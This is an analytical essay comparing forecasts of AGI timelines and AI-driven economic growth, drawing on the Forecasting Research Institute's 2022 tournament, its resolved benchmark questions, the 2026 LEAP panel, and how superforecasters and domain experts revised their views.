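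A tenfold limit does not by itself rule out explosive growth. If the economy reached that limit within 16 years, output would grow by more than 15% a year on average. If it took 50 years, the average would be under 5%. The growth rate therefore depends on how fast businesses reorganise, install the machines and retrain people. Slow enough adoption would keep growth below 15% in every year, which would explain how a forecaster could expect AGI but give growth above 15% only a 3% chance by 2100. A more complete case against explosive growth would need estimates of how much of the work humans would still do and how long adoption would take.

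Some critics of the explosive growth models still expect AI to be extremely powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu for relying on endogenous growth theory, in particular the *AK* model. It predicts an "intelligence explosion" and a much faster pace of change, but its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude below those of the three researchers. The superforecasters' combination of answers therefore has at least one detailed defence.

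### Forecasts of output in 2025 and 2026

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several recent scenarios for economic growth, which differ by a factor of more than 200. In the fastest, world output grows 15% in 2027 and 30% a year from 2028. In another, growth rises from about 2% a year to 18% by 2045. A modest scenario uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add roughly 1.25% to output over ten years, or about 0.12% a year.

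Arithmetic like Acemoglu's shows how AI could become very good at programming with hardly any effect on total output. If programming were 2% of all work and AI did it for free, moving the programmers to other jobs would raise output once, by about 2%, or 0.2% a year over ten years. People who expect a surge in output reply that programming is a special case, because better software speeds up AI research and so helps to automate the other 98%.

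*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) reported forecasts by economists, superforecasters and other groups. These groups expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, and by only about 4% if AI progressed rapidly. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, whose writer took part, the superforecasters and the economists had the same median (2.5%) and 90th percentile (5%). Superforecasters still did not expect a surge in growth after well over three years of fast progress in AI since the tournament, although this group was forecasting for one country and a different period.

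Metaculus users expect much faster growth than the superforecasters did. In October 2025, their forecast on *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) was a 58% chance of growth of at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. On another question, they gave a 43% chance that world output would double within four years at some point before 2050. Such a doubling requires at least one year of growth of about 19% or more, yet Metaculus users gave it more than ten times the probability that the superforecasters gave to 15% growth by 2100.

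None of these figures measures what AI has already added to output. World output hasn't grown by anything like 15% in any year since the tournament, but that is little evidence of what would happen after AGI. In their 2026 study, Karger and colleagues split the spread in the experts' forecasts into the part due to different views of how fast AI will progress and the part due to different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The second part was larger. Similarly, the superforecasters and experts of 2022 disagreed most about how likely AGI was to make output surge.

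## How accurate have these forecasters been on AI since 2022?

Forecasts for 2060 can't be scored yet, but the tournament also asked questions with deadlines of a few years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Overall, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the domain experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts.

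### The resolved questions

Three of the AI questions were about scores on benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY questions about long passages of text. Another question was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

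| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Higher score than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Higher score than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Higher score than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level result in July 2025, earlier than expected | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

About one in eleven events given a 9% chance should happen, so giving 9% to something that happens is not in itself a mistake. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But much the same improvements in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. They favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5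 to 1 if counted as one surprise, and by about 65 to 1 if counted as four. The lower figure is nearer the truth, and it is moderate evidence.

The size of the difference is a little surprising, because FRI's original report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says there was "little or no separation" between the groups' forecasts for 2030 on the same three benchmarks. Perhaps the groups' central forecasts for 2030 were close, but the superforecasters gave less weight to very fast progress before then.

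The superforecasters were more accurate than the domain experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Team 341 argued in its rationale that experts are too optimistic about their own field. That was true of the climate experts, but the AI experts were too pessimistic about theirs. The superforecasters also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they don't seem to expect slow progress in technology generally.

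Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

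Individual participants did no better than two very simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the extended trend. This mildly favours compute-based models, which mostly extrapolate trends. But FRI notes that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The cost of the largest training runs is better evidence for following trends, because the teams rejected a historical trend and would have been much more accurate if they had followed even a slower version of it.

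### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But it found that participants' scores on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the risk of various disasters by 2100, and none of the correlations were statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants had no consistent position on these risks.

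With 169 people, the study could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.15. It also tested beliefs about risk, and FRI's summary reports no such test for forecasts of when advanced AI or AGI would arrive. Since someone can expect AGI early and think it safe, it remains unknown whether the participants who did best on the benchmark questions had given earlier dates for AGI.

Some questions with a 2030 deadline directly test the groups' AGI timelines, but the results will be informative only if AI advances quickly. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, that will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought he was unlikely to.

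### Does a record in geopolitics count for AI?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an FRI report, most of them came through the original selection, and others joined by forecasting very accurately on Good Judgment Open, an online geopolitical tournament. The report cites research by Mellers and colleagues which found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. That shows their skill is more than luck, but the forecasts in that research were also geopolitical.

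*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, notes that skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another and that experts are often poor forecasters in their own subject. Distrusting the superforecasters on AI is therefore not enough reason to rely on specialists instead. The tournament also had few specialist forecasts to rely on, since only nine AI experts answered the advanced AI question and five answered the Bostrom question.

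Other contests are a better check on how well generalists and specialists forecast AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began paying professional forecasters to predict scores on benchmarks including MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best, while the superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the widest margins. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

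*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the opposite ranking, with experts underpredicting more than forecasters. In the sentence it quotes as support, Steinhardt says only that progress was faster than forecasters expected, which doesn't compare the two groups. The 2026 review's ranking is probably right, because the review separates the groups and the years and its ranking matches FRI's results. This agreement is stronger evidence because Hypermind's superforecasters and FRI's were recruited separately.

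The specialists' own record is still bad. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that AI researchers have historically been too pessimistic about AI progress. In 2022, their median survey estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2059, and a year later it was 2047. That twelve-year shift suggests that the earlier date was based on very little evidence.

The argument for still giving the superforecasters some authority is that they are practised at using base rates and have less invested in the field than people who work in it. Scott Alexander found that both groups in the tournament did well where there was plenty of history to go on. For example, they mostly extended the past rate when forecasting whether the World Health Organization would declare another emergency, and got similar answers. They began to disagree about things that had never happened, such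 as an engineered pandemic or advanced AI, where the superforecasters' main skill seems to be least useful.

### Four months of debate

The debate should have let each side learn from the other. Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had been methodically following Bayes' rule, which means updating on evidence in proportion to how much better it fits one hypothesis than another. Their explanation is that people were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

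Sharing evidence doesn't always bring careful forecasters closer to agreement, however. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2050 a 45% chance and another gives it 20%. Both judge a new result to be one and a half times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't. The first should move to 55% and the second to 27%, so the gap between them grows from 25 to 28 points. To converge, they would have to discuss why they started so far apart, for example whether to compare AI with past AI hype or with recent milestones.

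Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said that little of that discussion took place. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, the organisers spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions and asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Forty hours spread evenly over 59 questions is about 40 minutes each, including time to read what others had written.

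McCluskey also didn't notice any experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning, though he saw only part of the tournament. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. If other teams were like his, the superforecasters had little reason to defer to the experts.

McCluskey's account is also rare direct evidence of what superforecasters believed, since the team rationales are anonymous. He wrote that many of them suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Sceptics also mentioned that technologies such as the internet had added less to economic growth than people predicted. One participant thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, but came to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory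 of cause and effect. McCluskey suspected that this participant had similar objections that never came up. He admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped in 2022, because he had forgotten that intelligent people disagreed.

More time on a single subject did little to resolve the disagreement. In a 2023 follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people work together on AI risk alone. At the start, the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most, but even the best questions would have closed the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had written that long-term debates are "prone to stall out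 because we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two outside reviews of the tournament report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published a revised version of the report in 2025.

Alexander found the incentives reasonable and the forecasters competent, so he felt some obligation to move towards them and lowered his own probability of human extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He refused to go further mainly because McCluskey's account gave the arguments behind the numbers, and he recognised objections he had already rejected elsewhere. He also remarked that the participants had set the example by refusing to defer to one another. It is reasonable to treat the AGI dates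 the same way. A median from people with good records deserves some weight, but less when their reasons are known and the reader has already considered them.

### Superforecasters' dates in 2026

In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and they mostly didn't. Three years later, superforecasters gave very different answers in FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in June 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports that in the April and May 2026 wave, the median year for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

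The superforecasters' 2060 and 2047 dates answer two questions that differ in almost every respect, so they don't show that the group now expects AGI 13 years earlier.

| | Advanced AI question, 2022 | LEAP's AGI question, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a video game | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
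| Cost | No limit | At most five times that of human labour |
| Who decides | The question's criteria | More than half of LEAP's panelists |
| Condition | None | That this happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters' median | 2060 | 2047 |

The superforecasters' 2026 median of 2047 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so it is earlier than their unconditional median. The median superforecaster gave that agreement an 80% chance, which makes the unconditional chance by 2047 about 80% × 50%, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts 62.5% at about 2057 or 2058. If the superforecasters' forecasts were spread out in the same way, their unconditional median would be about 2055.

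The definition has the opposite effect, because doing nearly all the desk work in the economy better than most professionals is much harder than passing four tests. The same date on the 2026 question would therefore reflect a more optimistic view of AI. A footnote in FRI's post describes the target in even more demanding terms, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work.

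Panelists were also predicting how other panelists would vote. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks other panelists will take years to admit it should give a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had trouble with a similar question in LEAP's first report. It asked what share of panelists would later choose each of several scenarios for 2030, then treated the answers too much like probabilities of the scenarios. FRI revised both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after commenters on the post objected.

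The Bostrom question is a better comparison, because it also asks whether somebody will agree that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. In 2026 the figures for the panel's agreement were about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100, so the probability by mid-century about doubled while the probability by 2100 hardly changed. Most of the change seems to have come from the superforecasters, since the experts gave 45.5% by 2050 in 2022 and their 2026 answers imply about 40%. However, the 2026 panel has different members, and only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question in 2022.

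The change since the closing survey looks even larger. In the winter of 2022–23, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The 2026 figure is about three times as high, for AGI by 2047. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because the closing survey's AGI had to replace all human labour, including physical work, or cause an equally profound transformation.

LEAP has cleaner evidence of changing views because some people took part twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked them how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far but remained slightly below the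 experts.

By some measures, superforecasters are no longer more conservative about AI than experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030. In the panel's next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors. The panel's experts may also be more conservative than the tournament's, many of whom came from a community already worried about AI.

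FRI asked the 2026 panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary reports the dates without the panelists' reasons, so it is unclear which of the 2022 arguments the superforecasters gave up. They may no longer think AGI needs a breakthrough, or they may still think so but consider one more likely now.

The superforecasters may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. When the survey opened, the best model METR had measured could do software tasks an hour and a half long with 80% reliability, a measure called the 80% time horizon. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2026 was three and a half hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A further 13% increase by December would pass their forecast.

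### What the near-term errors imply for later dates

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected AI to reach some benchmark score in ten years and advanced AI to arrive in 2060, but AI reached the score in three years. If everything in AI is progressing at that faster rate, the 38 years from 2022 to 2060 shrink in the same proportion, to about 11, and the new date is 2033. If AI is only seven years ahead of the forecast, the new date is 2053. If the benchmark has nothing to do with the remaining obstacles to advanced AI, the date stays at 2060.

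The benchmark errors are clearly relevant to the advanced AI question, because two of its four tests, answering examination questions and solving programming problems, closely resemble MMLU and MATH. But the forecast date is when the last test is passed, so a forecaster who always expected the two-hour Turing test or *Montezuma's Revenge* to take longest could have badly misjudged the examination questions and still have the right date. The proportional revision to 2033 is therefore too large unless the errors extend to the test that takes longest to pass.

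Benchmark scores are less closely connected with AGI. Developers choose benchmarks that a program can score and then work to improve on them, so scores can rise faster than the ability to do a job. McCluskey thought that much of the disagreement in the tournament was about whether such scores reflect narrow optimisation or more general intelligence. Sceptics were making this distinction before the results came in. In a rationale that Hadshar quotes, Team 343 accepted that AI in specific domains had progressed much faster than many experts predicted, but wrote that this "is not the same as AGI".

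That defence is a better argument for the late dates than for the forecasters' judgement. In 2022, someone who expected benchmark progress to be fast but irrelevant to AGI should have predicted high scores. The superforecasters gave the actual scores probabilities between 7% and 20%, so on the whole they expected slow progress on the benchmarks too. They erred in the same direction on training costs and chip prices. At least part of their late date for AGI must have come from underestimating how fast the field was moving, and that part should be revised.

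How much AI progress since 2022 should have changed a forecaster's expected date for AGI depends on what else they believed. Someone certain that AGI needs an idea unrelated to current research could leave the date almost unchanged. Someone who gave that an even chance should move about half of their probability to the faster path. Superforecasters in 2026 seem closer to the second case, since they roughly doubled their estimate of the chance of AGI by mid-century but still left a one-in-five chance that it would not come before 2100.
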